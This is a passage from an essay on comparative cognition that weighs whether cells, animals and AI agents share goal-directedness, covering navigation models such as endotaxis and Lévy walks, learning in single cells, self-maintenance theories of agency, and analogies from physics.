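The virtual odour at x of water at y is the overlap v(x) · v(y). If the gain g is small, the odour is multiplied by roughly g for each step of the shortest route between x and y.

In the four-room ring with a gain of ¼, map activity is 7/24 in the animal's own room, 2/24 in the two rooms next to it and 1/24 in the room opposite. These are exactly a quarter of the numbers in the successor table. If there is water in D, its odour is 58/576 in D, 32/576 in A and C and 22/576 in B, so the animal can follow it from any room. Someone who recorded only the map activity could not tell whether the animal was using endotaxis or the successor representation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge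 the similarity but point out that γ in the successor representation sets how much the animal discounts the future, while the gain in endotaxis is a property of its neurons.

Changes in the environment can distinguish the two schemes. In the basic version of endotaxis, connections never weaken, so an animal would still be guided toward water through a door that has since closed. A variant gradually forgets connections the animal no longer uses. The changing floor that de Cothi and colleagues built would be a good place to compare both versions with the successor representation.

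Endotaxis works best over short distances. If the gain is too low, the odour fades into the noise after a few steps, and if it is too high, the animal gets trapped at false peaks. In simulations with 1% noise, navigation was perfect over about nine steps. In the mouse labyrinth, where no two places are more than 12 steps apart, the simulated animal reached its goal about 100 times faster than a random walker. The same circuit did fairly well at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. It made no mistakes within nine moves of the solution, but the full puzzle took 15 moves.

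The model predicts goal cells that fire across a wide area, most strongly near the goal, starting on the animal's first visit. Researchers have found cells with similarly wide firing areas in rat cortex, and others in the hippocampus that suddenly begin to fire for a particular place. Rats at a junction often sway from side to side as if sniffing the options, even when there is nothing to smell. The mushroom body, a structure in insect brains, has roughly the wiring the model requires, with many selective cells feeding a few output cells that guide turning.

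All of this would fit other theories too. A rat that sways at a junction might be imagining each route in turn, as a planner would. Unlike them, endotaxis predicts that goal signals unrelated to smell reach the circuit that controls odour-following. *Endotaxis* proposes tracing that circuit, probably in an insect first. If disabling the circuit then stopped the insect from finding an odourless goal, that would be strong evidence for the theory.

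Endotaxis doesn't explain some mouse behaviour. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* reports that mice can take shortcuts between rewards using only a fixed starting point and a sense of their own movements. Endotaxis's virtual odour exists only at places the animal has already explored and connected, so it can't guide a mouse across new ground.

Organisms also follow real odours in different ways. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals How Fruit Flies Navigate Odor Plumes Using Directional Memory* (2026) describes fruit flies that kept to one edge of a plume of vinegar scent, rather than walking upwind through the middle as researchers expected. They darted into the scent, turned out of it, walked through clean air and then came back. A bacterium that climbs a gradient does nothing like this. So even if mice reuse an ancestral circuit for following odours, it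 might share little with the bacterium's beyond trial and error.

A navigator can sometimes get round a wall to an odour without a learned map. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports simulations of an untrained network wired like a fly's brain and nerve cord. In an arena with a long S-shaped route, the intact network reached all three odour sources in every run, while a rewired version reached an average of 0.4 sources. A simple program that slid along walls did at least as well as the intact network in all nine arenas.

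### Lévy walks

Very different creatures can also look alike when they search at random. In a *Lévy walk*, a searcher takes many short steps and a few very long ones, and the probability density of a step of length l follows

p(l) ∝ l^(−μ), with 1 < μ ≤ 3.

If μ is 2, doubling a step's length makes it a quarter as likely, whether the step is a metre or a kilometre long.

*Levy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses* (Viswanathan, Afanasyev and colleagues, 1996) reported this pattern in seabirds. Loggers on the legs of five albatrosses recorded wet and dry periods, and the researchers treated each dry period as a flight. The 363 flights fitted a μ of about 2. Later mathematical work showed that Lévy walkers can search efficiently because they spend less time revisiting the same ground. Biologists soon reported the pattern in many other species, which suggested that the same effective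 search rule had evolved throughout the animal kingdom.

*Revisiting Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses, bumblebees and deer* (2007), by Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, showed that some of the longest flights had never happened. The original analysis had counted time with dry legs as flight, but albatrosses sitting on their nests also have dry legs. Satellite data showed that a bird credited with a 46-hour flight had spent the first 41 hours on the island. In the original data, 25 of 363 flights lasted more than 15 hours, which matches the roughly one in 15 expected from a power law with a μ of 2 and a minimum flight of one hour. After the correction, the longest flight was 20 hours instead of 99, and the flights no longer followed a power law. A new set of 1,416 flights by 20 birds did not follow one either. Several of the original researchers, including Viswanathan,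 helped write the correction.

The earlier studies also plotted their data on logarithmic axes and looked for a straight line, which was misleading because many curves look straight on such axes. Edwards and colleagues compared the power law with an exponential curve, which is what a searcher produces if it is equally likely to stop at any moment. The exponential fitted both sets of deer data better, and neither set of bumblebee data gave convincing support for a power law. The deer data recorded how long deer spent biting off and chewing food at each spot, rather than how they moved.

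Some of the cases have since regained support. Reynolds (2018), in *Current status and future directions of Lévy walk research*, accepts the criticism of the early studies but cites later evidence from molluscs, honeybees, marine predators, human hunter-gatherers and immune T cells. The T cells make Lévy walks in the brain but not in other tissues. For albatrosses, *Lévy patterns in seabirds are multifaceted describing both spatial and temporal patterning* cites flight times that follow a power law when food is scarce, and *The Lévy flight foraging hypothesis* (2025) describes GPS records with both Lévy and ordinary random patterns. The evidence for sharks and other marine predators is less secure than Reynolds suggests, because *Incorrect Likelihood Methods Were Used to Infer Scaling Laws* disputes the statistics behind some of those results.

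Even a secure case says little about how the animal searches, because many processes lead to the same curve. Suppose that a searcher is equally likely to stop at any moment, but that its stopping rate λ varies from place to place, with every value between 0 and Λ equally common. Each place then gives an exponential curve, but all of them together give

p(l) = (1/Λ) ∫₀^Λ λe^(−λl) dλ ≈ 1/(Λl²)

for long steps. This is a Lévy walk's power law with a μ of 2, from a searcher that has no rule for making Lévy walks.

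The causes of Lévy patterns in real organisms are just as varied. *On the Origin and Characteristics of Noise-Induced Lévy Walks of E. Coli* attributes the bacterium's long runs to random fluctuations inside the cell. Reynolds suggests that the albatross pattern may be a by-product of following smells, that the mud snail's may come from chaotic activity in its neurons, and that some seeds trace Lévy patterns because of the weather at takeoff. Hills, Kalff and Wiener (2013), in *Adaptive Lévy Processes and Area-Restricted Search in Human Foraging*, point out that people can produce similar patterns simply by searching more carefully where they have just found something. A true Lévy walker ignores what it finds, so an experimenter could distinguish it from this kind of searcher by adding food and seeing whether the next steps get shorter.

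Two mathematical papers reach different conclusions about how useful the inverse-square pattern is. *Inverse square Lévy walks are not optimal search strategies for d≥2* (2020) shows that a μ of 2 isn't generally the best choice in two or more dimensions, and that a small change, such as giving the searcher a short memory, can greatly shift the best value. It concludes that finding the pattern in an animal is no evidence that natural selection favoured it for searching. Guinard and Korman (2020), in *Intermittent Inverse-Square Lévy Walks are Optimal for Finding Targets of All Sizes*, prove that the pattern is extremely efficient for a searcher that moves in a limited flat area, notices targets only between steps and doesn't know their size. Both results can be right because they rest on different assumptions about the searcher. Lévy walks therefore give decent support to the descriptive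 reading but almost none to the mechanistic one.

### A toolbox in place of an algorithm

Jeffery, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, offer a framework for comparing species without assuming that they all use one method. It sorts the tools of navigation into four levels:

- *Sensorimotor* tools link a sensation directly to a movement, as when a sea urchin larva swims up until the light gets too bright.
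- *Spatial primitives* supply one piece of spatial information, such as a direction, a distance or a familiar landmark.
- *Spatial constructs* combine these pieces into vectors, routes or maps.
- *Spatial symbols* include signposts and perhaps the honeybee's waggle dance, which indicates the direction and distance of flowers.

On this view, the bacterium has only tools of the first kind, a rat has at least the first three kinds and a person has all four. Information also flows down the levels, so a bird's map can affect how it uses its compass.

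The best candidate for a shared algorithm in animals is probably *path integration*, in which an animal adds up the distance and direction of each stretch it travels to keep track of the way home. Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone (2025), in *The Map's Design*, describe desert ants that wander for more than a kilometre over featureless salt pans and then run straight back to the nest. Rodents can do something similar. But the inputs differ even among insects, since ants measure distance partly by counting their steps and bees partly by how fast the scenery moves past them. Flies and mammals both have neurons that track the direction the animal is facing, and Jeffery and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the two groups inherited these from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. One could reasonably say that these animals share the algorithm of adding vectors, but that would leave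 out bacteria, which don't add vectors.

Researchers have long disputed whether insects also have maps. In 1986, James Gould caught honeybees as they left the hive for a feeding site and released them somewhere else. They flew straight towards the feeding site, which Gould took as evidence of a map. Fred Dyer's 1991 experiments suggested that bees could do this only when they could see landmarks they knew from their usual route.

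In 2014, James Cheeseman, Randolf Menzel and colleagues used an anaesthetic to shift bees' internal clocks, so that the bees misread the position of the sun. The bees set off in the wrong direction but corrected themselves, and got home about as quickly as other bees. The researchers concluded that bees must have a map. A group of critics replied that a bee could do the same by comparing the skyline with remembered views. The toolbox review, which Menzel co-wrote, describes how desert ants use skylines in this way. Each remembered view is linked to a direction of travel, and the ant never works out where it is.

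Experiments with ants have given clearer evidence against a general map. Rüdiger Wehner and colleagues trained desert ants to take one route out to food and a different one home. When the researchers moved homeward-bound ants onto the outward route, the ants did not treat it as a way home, although they had walked it many times. An animal with a single map of both routes should have known where it was. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mushroom body might join remembered views into a map, but their proposal would have to account for this failure. Connections learned on the way out might work in only one direction, whereas in the simulations of endotaxis they work in both.

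### Birds, mammals and people

Birds and mammals both have place cells and a hippocampus that changes in function along its length. But some primates and some birds also have *view cells*, which fire when the animal looks at a particular place, wherever it is standing. Researchers have not reported these in rodents. Monkeys are much more closely related to rats than to birds, so this difference seems to depend more on eyesight than on ancestry. Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone suggest that animals with sharp vision find distant landmarks more useful. They add that rats may also have view cells, which could have gone undetected because it is hard to tell exactly where a rat is looking.

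People don't all navigate in the same way either. In 2003, Giuseppe Iaria and colleagues put people in a virtual maze with eight arms, which they could solve by using landmarks or by counting arms from a starting point. About half began with each strategy, and some of those who used landmarks switched to counting with practice. So one algorithm may not fit even a single person for a whole experiment. The people studied by de Cothi and colleagues also seemed to switch, from planning early on to a successor representation later.

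Studies of individual differences give a more unified picture, though they don't show that people share an algorithm. Margherita Malanchini and colleagues gave a large group of young British twins a range of spatial tests, including navigation in a virtual world, and reported in 2020 that a single general spatial ability accounted for much of what the tests had in common. But virtual tests are a slightly doubtful guide to real navigation, because an earlier study by Mary Hegarty and colleagues found that paper-and-pencil spatial tests predicted how well people learned a layout from a video or computer display much better than how well they learned one by walking through it. A general ability could also support different algorithms, just as fitness helps people both run and swim fast even though the movements differ.

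### Grid cells in artificial networks

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind trained an artificial neural network to do path integration, which here meant tracking a simulated rat's position from its speed and changes of direction. Some of the network's units came to fire at locations that formed a triangular lattice, much like grid cells, which also seem to respond when people think about abstract relations. Another group reported similar results that year. It seemed that any system that learned path integration would develop the same code, whether it was made of neurons or software, which would have been strong evidence for substrate independence.

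Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested how far this result depended on the researchers' own choices. They trained thousands of networks with different designs, and reported in 2022 that most learned to track position but few developed grid-like units. Much depended on how the researchers encoded position in the output they trained the networks to produce. Grid-like units appeared reliably when this target output had a peak of activity surrounded by a dip, and small changes to that shape could remove them. The activity of real place cells doesn't generally have this shape. The grid-like units therefore depended more on the researchers' choices than the first reports suggested.

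Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked on some of the earlier networks, replied that their theory had already predicted when lattices should appear. They argued that it is useful to know which conditions produce grid cells, since the brain may meet those conditions too. That is a fair point, but it makes the original claim much narrower. Path integration alone doesn't force a network to use a grid, so finding one in both a rat and a program would suggest that they share a constraint beyond the task. The theorem about agents whose memories must match has the same limit, because it concerns which situations an agent tells apart, not how it stores them. Even in rats, the regular lattice breaks down when the animals move in three dimensions. Jeffery and colleagues suggest that the neat pattern seen in laboratory boxes may be a side effect of whatever grid cells actually do.

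## Objections from biology: ancestry, mechanism and self-maintenance

Comparing how rats, people and programs get lost assumes that two navigators are alike if they do the same job in the same way. Biologists often judge likeness by common ancestry instead. A bat's wing and a human arm do different jobs, but biologists count them as the same limb because both come from the forelimb of a common ancestor. By this standard, a bacterium and a rat could behave alike without having any ability in common, and an AI agent would be excluded from the comparison because it has no ancestors.

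### A tooth, a tusk and a song

In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Figdor (2022) argues that cognitive science should compare species as the rest of biology does. Biologists distinguish a *character*, a trait that several species can share, from a *phenotype*, the form it takes in one of them. A person's upper left canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk look and work nothing alike, but they are the same character because both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Biologists call such traits *homologous*, and call traits that evolved independently in separate lineages *convergent*. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, Figdor (2023) gives the example of communication by sound, which appears to have evolved separately in birds, mammals and amphibians.

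Researchers in *basal cognition*, who look for cognitive abilities in cells, tissues and organisms without brains, usually define an ability by what it achieves. One of their definitions of decision making begins with "the ability to combine information from multiple sources and act". This definition doesn't mention a body, so it fits a bacterium, an oak tree and a person. Figdor objects that behaviour evolves together with the bodies that produce it. If bacteria, plants and people have the same ability, some behavioural trait must have stayed the same through the origin of complex cells and then of many-celled bodies, although both events transformed what organisms could do. Figdor considers that highly implausible without specific evidence.

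This objection is to *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, so anything that can fill that role can have the state. Figdor argues that functionalism is compatible with evolution only if the role and the body evolve together. This position denies substrate independence for living things.

Figdor allows that some functions may carry over from one branch of life to another. Figdor says explicitly in the 2022 paper that it is not an argument against basal cognition, and in the 2023 paper expects many cognitive traits to be convergent and leaves open which biological details matter to cognition, if any do. The objection is about the burden of proof. Human white blood cells and *E. coli*, for instance, both climb chemical gradients but use unrelated receptors, so a biologist who credits them with the same ability has to say what they share besides the description.

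In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett doubt that convergent evolution gives distantly related animals the same cognitive mechanisms. They argue that cognition can't be separated from the body, whereas many psychologists think that intelligence evolved separately in apes, crows and octopuses, much as wings did in birds and bats. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and an amputated arm goes on exploring. An octopus that solves the same problem as a monkey may well control itself quite differently.

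They also cite experiments in which the body affected the results of what looked like tests of pure thought. In one classic test, a baby watches someone hide a toy several times in one place and then in another. Young babies tend to keep reaching for the old place, which psychologists took to mean that they had no stable idea of the object. But a baby who fails can pass if the experimenter straps weights to its arms at the right moment, or stands it up. In another study, researchers performed a sleight-of-hand trick for three species of monkey. The two species with at least partly opposable thumbs usually fell for it, while marmosets, which can't make the grip the trick relies on, seldom did.

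These results show that an animal's body affects what it expects and remembers. They are weaker evidence that nothing general remains once the body is accounted for, because the weights may make the old reaching movement feel unfamiliar. If so, the test partly measured a reaching habit.

### What old ion channels can show

Levin also appeals to ancestry in his reply. If neurons inherited their ion channels and electrical connections from older cells, goal-seeking might be homologous in a brain and a regenerating flatworm, and homology is the kind of evidence Figdor wants.

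But Figdor also mentions the gene Pax-6, which mammals and flies inherited from a common ancestor and which plays a key role in building the eyes of both. The eyes themselves are not homologous. A mammal's eye works like a camera, while a fly's is a cluster of many small units. Ion channels could easily be a similar case, inherited from a common ancestor but used in goal-seeking systems that were not. To show that goal-seeking itself is inherited, biologists would have to trace the arrangement that detects and corrects errors from one lineage to the next, not just the channels.

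The reply is also hard to reconcile with substrate independence. If worms and brains pursue goals in similar ways because they inherited the same channels, then shared material explains the similarity, and there is no reason to expect it in silicon. Convergence would support Levin better, because if several lineages had built the same feedback loop from unrelated parts, the task would probably require that loop. The integral feedback found in both bacteria and cruise control is a modest example.

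The argument from the age of ion channels does not apply to AI systems. Language models have a sort of ancestry, since they learn from human writing, and a model that picks up a useless key may be copying what people do in stories and games. But writing records what people did, not the circuits that produced the behavior, so the mechanism a model develops need not resemble ours.

The objection from ancestry therefore threatens the kind reading, at least for anyone who defines cognitive kinds by descent, as biologists do with teeth and limbs. It doesn't affect the descriptive reading, because one equation can fit two unrelated things. It doesn't refute the mechanistic reading either, but it does rule out one way of supporting it. Figdor points out that how strongly an ability in one species supports a conclusion about another depends on how the two species are related. If rats plan their routes,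 mice probably do too. AI agents share no ancestry with rats, so researchers have to examine an agent's internal workings to find out whether it plans.

### Learning to ignore a tap

Another objection is that cells may do too little to justify the comparison. Hartl and colleagues' principle requires a cognitive system to revise its internal space after new experience, so a cell that couldn't learn would fail to meet one half of the principle.

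The evidence is good for *habituation*, in which a response to a harmless stimulus weakens with repetition. *Stentor coeruleus* is a single cell about a millimetre long that anchors itself in ponds and filters food from the water. It contracts into a ball when jolted and can't feed in that state, so it benefits from ignoring harmless jolts, and it does so after enough taps on its dish. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour also found habituation in the slime mould *Physarum*. The slime mould was slow at first to cross a bridge laced with quinine or caffeine to reach food. Over several days it learned to cross without delay, but it was slow again after a break from the chemical.

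*Stentor* also relearns faster than it learns. In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, Harvard researchers tapped each dish 60 times, let the cells rest for one to five hours, and tapped 60 more times. They recorded 144,000 responses from 1,200 cells. The cells habituated faster in the second series, but that could have been only because they hadn't fully recovered from the first.

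To find out, the researchers worked out what a cell with a single memory would do. Suppose that taps raise some quantity x inside the cell, that x leaks away during rest, and that the probability of contracting, y, depends only on x. During a regular series of taps,

dx/dt = f(x) and y = g(x),

so the speed at which y falls depends only on the present value of y. Imagine a cell that starts with an 80% chance of contracting, falls to 20%, and recovers to 60% while it rests. When the taps resume, it is in exactly the state it was in when it first passed 60%, so it should continue from there at the same speed as before. The real cells did not follow the same curve twice. They must therefore keep at least one further quantity, which outlasts the first. That is more than the running total of errors in the simplest model of *E. coli*. One of the paper's reviewers, who had long suspected that incomplete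 recovery explained the effect, called the result "very strong and important".

How the cell does this is less clear. UCSF (2026) announced that *Stentor* learns with molecular machinery like that of human neurons. But the study behind the announcement, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Albright and colleagues, 2026), found that the cells habituated faster when drugs stopped them from making new proteins, which is contrary to what such drugs do in animals. Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, suggests that *Stentor* seems to store the memory by tagging proteins it already has, so a cell that has stopped making new ones may have more energy for tagging.

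A cell and a neuron can evidently share some molecules and still form memories by different steps. The mechanistic reading is more plausible at a more abstract level. PRBB's *Single cells are capable of learning* describes how groups in Barcelona and at Harvard modelled ways that small molecular circuits could produce habituation. A chain of leaky stores, each feeding the next, can imitate much of what *Stentor* does, and psychologists had already used such chains to model habituation in animals. But leaky stores are very common and also occur in nonliving systems, such as a bucket with a hole in it.

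### Linking one event with another

*Associative learning* is harder, because the learner has to connect two events. In *Where Association Ends*, Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms. They found increasing evidence of associative learning in many groups of invertebrates but "no adequate evidence" in single-celled organisms such as paramecia and *Physarum*, despite more than a century of attempts to show it.

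The dispute goes back to the American psychologist Beatrice Gelber, who in the 1950s repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of paramecia, which eat bacteria. Later, the paramecia gathered around the wire even when it was clean. Critics objected that the coated wire had left bacteria in the water, so the paramecia could have been gathering where the food was. Others could not reproduce the effect, though their experiments also had problems. According to The Scientist, the Harvard neuroscientist Sam Gershman, who has re-examined the work, thinks Gelber was "really onto something".

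Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes a later experiment in which paramecia received an electric shock together with a tone, and came to react to the tone alone. They remembered the connection for at least 24 hours, lost it when the tone kept coming without a shock, and learned it again when the pairing resumed. They also seemed to distinguish a 300-hertz tone from a 500-hertz one. This looks very much like conditioning in animals, but other attempts to condition such cells with shock or heat failed.

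More recent work used amoebae, which normally crawl towards the negative electrode in an electric field. Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues, in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, put an attractive peptide at the positive electrode while the field was on. Afterwards, many of the cells crawled to the positive electrode even without the peptide. The researchers reported the effect in more than one species, which makes a fluke less likely, but replication by laboratories with no stake in the idea would make the result more convincing.

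The newest result comes from Gershman's group, which studied the single-celled organism *Stentor*. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reports that the cells received a weak tap every 45 seconds, followed one second later by a strong tap. At first, few cells contracted at the weak tap. Over the first ten or so pairings, more did, as if it signaled the strong tap, but this response faded with further pairings.

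A rise followed by a fall is unusual for a learning curve, but it makes sense if the cells were learning the connection between the taps while also habituating to both. The rise alone could instead occur because a strong tap makes a cell more likely to contract in response to any stimulus. Giving other cells the same taps at unrelated times can separate these explanations. If those cells also become more likely to contract, no association is needed to explain the rise.

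Failures to condition cells are also hard to interpret. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports that planarians didn't learn to associate light with shock or with ultraviolet light, even though they have brains. A failed experiment may therefore reflect the choice of stimuli more than the organism's abilities.

Some single cells can probably form simple associations, though the evidence is much weaker than it is for habituation. Even conclusive evidence wouldn't show that a cell is goal-directed in the psychologists' sense, which requires knowing what one's own action does, not just linking two events. Presumably, the chicks that chased a retreating food bowl could link two events but couldn't grasp what their own actions did.

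This gap in the evidence is a problem for the kind reading if it puts cells in the same kind as rats whose behavior has not yet become habitual. It is a smaller problem for the mechanistic reading, because habituation already shows that experience can change how a cell responds. The descriptive reading doesn't require cells to learn.

### Something at stake

Even if biologists agreed that cells have goals, some people would still deny that an AI agent has any, because nothing that happens matters to it.

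This objection originated in the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. Sims explains in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that the theory defines a living thing by its ability to continually produce the network of processes that makes it up and to maintain a boundary, such as a membrane, between itself and everything else. Maturana and Varela concluded that being alive already makes something cognitive. Not everyone who starts from biology agrees, but many still link cognition to self-maintenance. Keijzer, for example, counts as cognitive any structures, processes and outside events that a living system uses to maintain its metabolism.

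Later theorists turned this into an account of goals. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, who take an approach called *enactive*, proposed that an agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms that come from its need to sustain itself. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich defend a closely related *organisational* account. They point out that an organism's parts depend on one another. For example, the heart moves blood through the vessels, and both heart and vessels need that blood to stay alive. The organism's activity therefore helps explain why it exists, and this gives the activity a purpose that nobody outside has to supply.

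In 2024, the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued that organisms have to work out what is relevant to them before they can solve any problem, and that no algorithm can do this for them. In the Brain Inspired episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger objects that Newell and Simon's picture of thought as a search through a problem space leaves out how the problem is found. He argues that a bacterium can tell sugar from poison, without thinking about either, because it has to work to stay in existence. A computer running an AI program doesn't have to do this work, so on his account nothing is good or bad for it, and any values it has come from whoever programmed it.

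Laid out step by step, the argument is:

1. A system has goals of its own only if some outcomes are good or bad for it.
2. Outcomes are good or bad for a system only if it has to maintain itself by its own activity.
3. Organisms have to do this, and present AI systems do not.
4. So organisms have goals of their own, and present AI systems do not.

An advantage of this argument is that it explains mistakes. *E. coli* will swim towards a chemical called alpha-methylaspartate, which it can't use as food. This is successful pursuit of a goal under the definitions based on persistence, but an error under the organisational account, because the swimming does nothing to maintain the cell. A thermostat stuck at 30 degrees is in error only because the householder wants a different temperature.

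But the bacterium in this example follows a receptor that evolution supplied, and the receptor responds whether or not the chemical benefits the cell. An engineer could give a robot a similar detector. Both would then have built-in preferences, so these can't be the difference between them, and the argument depends entirely on step 2.

#### A robot, a virus and an ant

A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charging dock when its battery runs low. It has to act to keep going, so on a loose reading of step 2 it would have goals. Organisational theorists would say that it only has to act to stay switched on. If its battery runs flat, it works as well as ever once someone recharges it, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. More importantly, the bacterium makes its own membrane and enzymes, while the robot's wheels and circuits come from a factory and wear out.

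That distinction is real, but it isn't obvious why goals should depend on it. If the robot's owner destroyed any robot found with a flat battery, the robot's existence would depend on what it does, just as the bacterium's does, but it still couldn't make its own parts. If it still had no goals, then needing to act to survive wouldn't be enough for having them, and the theorist would have to explain why a system must also make its own parts.

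A virus outside a cell is an easier case because it is an inert particle that does nothing to preserve itself. The account gives it no goals, and few people would object. Inside a cell, the virus's genes redirect the cell's machinery to make more viruses, and some biologists regard the infected cell as the living form of the virus. That cell maintains itself for a while, but everything it makes leads up to its bursting. Its needs-based goal of staying intact fits the account, but its apparent goal of destroying itself does not.

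A sterile worker ant raises the same difficulty in an animal that plainly has goals. She eats, heals and replaces her cells, so she meets the self-maintenance requirement. But her own survival doesn't explain why she spends her life feeding her mother's offspring or why, in some species, she will rupture her own body to cover an attacker in sticky fluid.

| | Must act to keep going | Makes its own parts | Main activity serves its own survival |
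|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Recharging robot | Yes | No | Docking does, cleaning does not |
| Virus outside a cell | No | No | It has no activity |
| Sterile worker ant | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Language-model agent | No | No | No |

Organisational theorists can reply that the colony also maintains itself, and that the ant's sacrifice serves the colony. This is sensible biology, but it implies that a part can get its goals from the larger system it serves. An AI agent that keeps a hospital's software running also serves a larger system, one whose people have a great deal at stake. To count the ant but not the agent as having goals, the theorist has to add that the part must maintain itself too. The ant then has goals because she is alive, but what she pursues comes mostly from the colony, so the link between having a stake and having a particular goal becomes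 rather weak.

Giving an AI agent the goal of surviving would not answer the objection either. Someone could prompt an agent to keep its own server running and paid for, and it might do that very competently. But survival would then be another goal someone had given it, whereas Jaeger and the organisational theorists use the need to survive to explain why a system has goals at all.

#### Levin's answer

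In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin rejects the division between organisms and machines on which the argument seems to rest. Embryos develop gradually from chemistry to minds, with no moment at which purpose first appears. Engineers can already combine living cells with circuitry, and anyone who believes in a sharp line has to say which side these hybrids are on. Levin also asks why only evolution, a long process of trial and error, should be able to make minds when engineers can use trial and error too.

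These are good arguments against a sharp line, but Jaeger's objection doesn't depend on one. Jaeger compares the distinction to baldness, which is real even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Jaeger accepts that a person with a few artificial neurons would remain the same person, but doubts that this would hold if all the neurons were replaced, because neurons also maintain themselves and respond to their surroundings in ways that no list of functions fully captures. Jaeger also said on Brain Inspired that a future machine might have real judgement if it could maintain and manufacture itself, though nothing like that is in sight.

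That concession makes the self-maintenance objection compatible with substrate independence. The test is how a system is organised, so a silicon system that rebuilt itself would pass. On this point, Jaeger is closer to Levin than to Figdor.

Levin's deeper answer is that calling a system a "machine", like saying it has a "goal", is a claim about which tools work on it, not about what it is. Treating a body as a mechanism works for a surgeon but not for a psychotherapist. This answer removes the dispute about machines, but it also weakens the kind reading. If there is no fact about what a system is, Levin can say at most that the same tools work on a cell, a rat and an AI agent, which fits the descriptive reading.

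So the self-maintenance objection threatens the kind reading for today's AI agents, although step 2 needs a better defence than the robot and ant examples provide. The objection has little force against the mechanistic reading, since a thermostat and a cell could correct errors in the same way even if only the cell's survival were at stake. Jaeger raises a difficulty for the descriptive reading, which is that organisms change their own rules over time, so any model of them will eventually leave something out. An incomplete model can still predict well, but a fair test of the descriptive reading fixes the state space in advance, and an organism that finds a new way to live may leave that space.

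## Whether a shared model shows a shared kind

Much of the appeal of saying that a cell, a rat and an AI agent are goal-directed in the same sense comes from the fact that one model can describe all three. In full, the argument would go like this:

1. One model describes how a cell, a rat and an AI agent reach their goals.
2. That model captures what it is to be goal-directed.
3. Nothing in the model depends on what a system is made of.
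4. So a cell, a rat and an AI agent are goal-directed in the same sense.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It is easy to grant that nothing in the model depends on material, because equations about states, errors and policies contain no terms for proteins or silicon. The claim that one model fits all three is just the descriptive reading. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2, which is easy to skip because people tend to go straight from "the same equation fits" to "these are the same sort of thing".

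### A spring, a circuit and a motor

A mass m on a spring of stiffness k moves back and forth. So does the electric charge in a circuit made of a coil with inductance L and a capacitor with capacitance C. If x is the mass's distance from its resting place and q is the charge, then

m d²x/dt² + kx = 0 and L d²q/dt² + q/C = 0.

The same equation, with different letters, describes a mass on a spring and a circuit with a coil and a capacitor. A one-kilogram mass on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre takes 0.63 seconds per cycle, and so does a circuit with a coil of one henry and a capacitor of 0.01 farads.

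Much of what we know about a mass on a spring carries over to a circuit with an inductor and a capacitor. Quadrupling the mass doubles the length of the spring's cycle, and quadrupling the inductance does the same for the circuit. Engineers once studied car suspensions by building the corresponding circuits and measuring their voltages. Other knowledge, such as how parts fail, doesn't carry over. Springs rust and snap, while capacitors fail when the voltage breaks down their insulation.

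The mass and the circuit belong to one kind because "harmonic oscillator" is a name for anything that obeys this equation, but someone who has to repair them would class them separately. Step 2 amounts to the claim that "goal-directed" is the same sort of term, so that any system that fits the model is goal-directed.

A small change to the spring shows why that is doubtful. With some friction, c, and a resting place at x₀, the equation becomes

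m d²x/dt² + c dx/dt + k(x − x₀) = 0,

and the mass ends up at x₀ wherever it starts. An engineer can make a weight on a smooth rail obey exactly the same equation without a spring. A sensor measures the weight's position and speed, a chip subtracts a stored x₀ from the position, and a motor pushes with a force of −k(x − x₀) − c dx/dt. The motor system has a set point and computes an error. The spring has neither and resembles the ball in a bowl. Someone who saw only a recording of the two weights could not tell them apart, but cutting the sensor's wire would stop one from returning to x₀, and the other has no wire to cut.

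A defender of the argument can choose a more demanding model that requires a stored set point and a part that compares it with the present state. That would exclude the spring and make step 2 more believable, but it would also make it harder to show that one model fits every case. It is unclear whether a flatworm's tissue compares its body with a stored target, and a transformer's forward pass apparently has nothing to compare its answer with. The free energy principle, by contrast, fits so many systems that fitting it can hardly be what makes something goal-directed.

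### When the details provably don't matter

Physicists sometimes have better grounds for grouping unlike things under one model. Above 647 kelvin and 22.9 megapascals, water no longer separates into liquid and vapour. Carbon dioxide reaches this *critical point* at 304 kelvin and 7.2 megapascals. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density between liquid and vapour follows

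|ρ_liquid − ρ_vapour| ∝ [(T_c − T)/T_c]^β.

Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, describes how similarly different substances behave near their critical points. In 1945, E. A. Guggenheim plotted the temperatures and densities of eight fluids, scaled to their critical values, and the data all fell on one curve. The exponent β, which describes how the density difference between liquid and vapour shrinks near the critical temperature, is about 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon. Magnets also lose their magnetism at a critical temperature, with the same exponent within experimental error. Halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the density difference in a fluid, or the magnetisation of a block of iron, by about a fifth. In a model of a magnetic film one layer thick, β is 1/8, and the same step reduces the magnetisation by only 8%.

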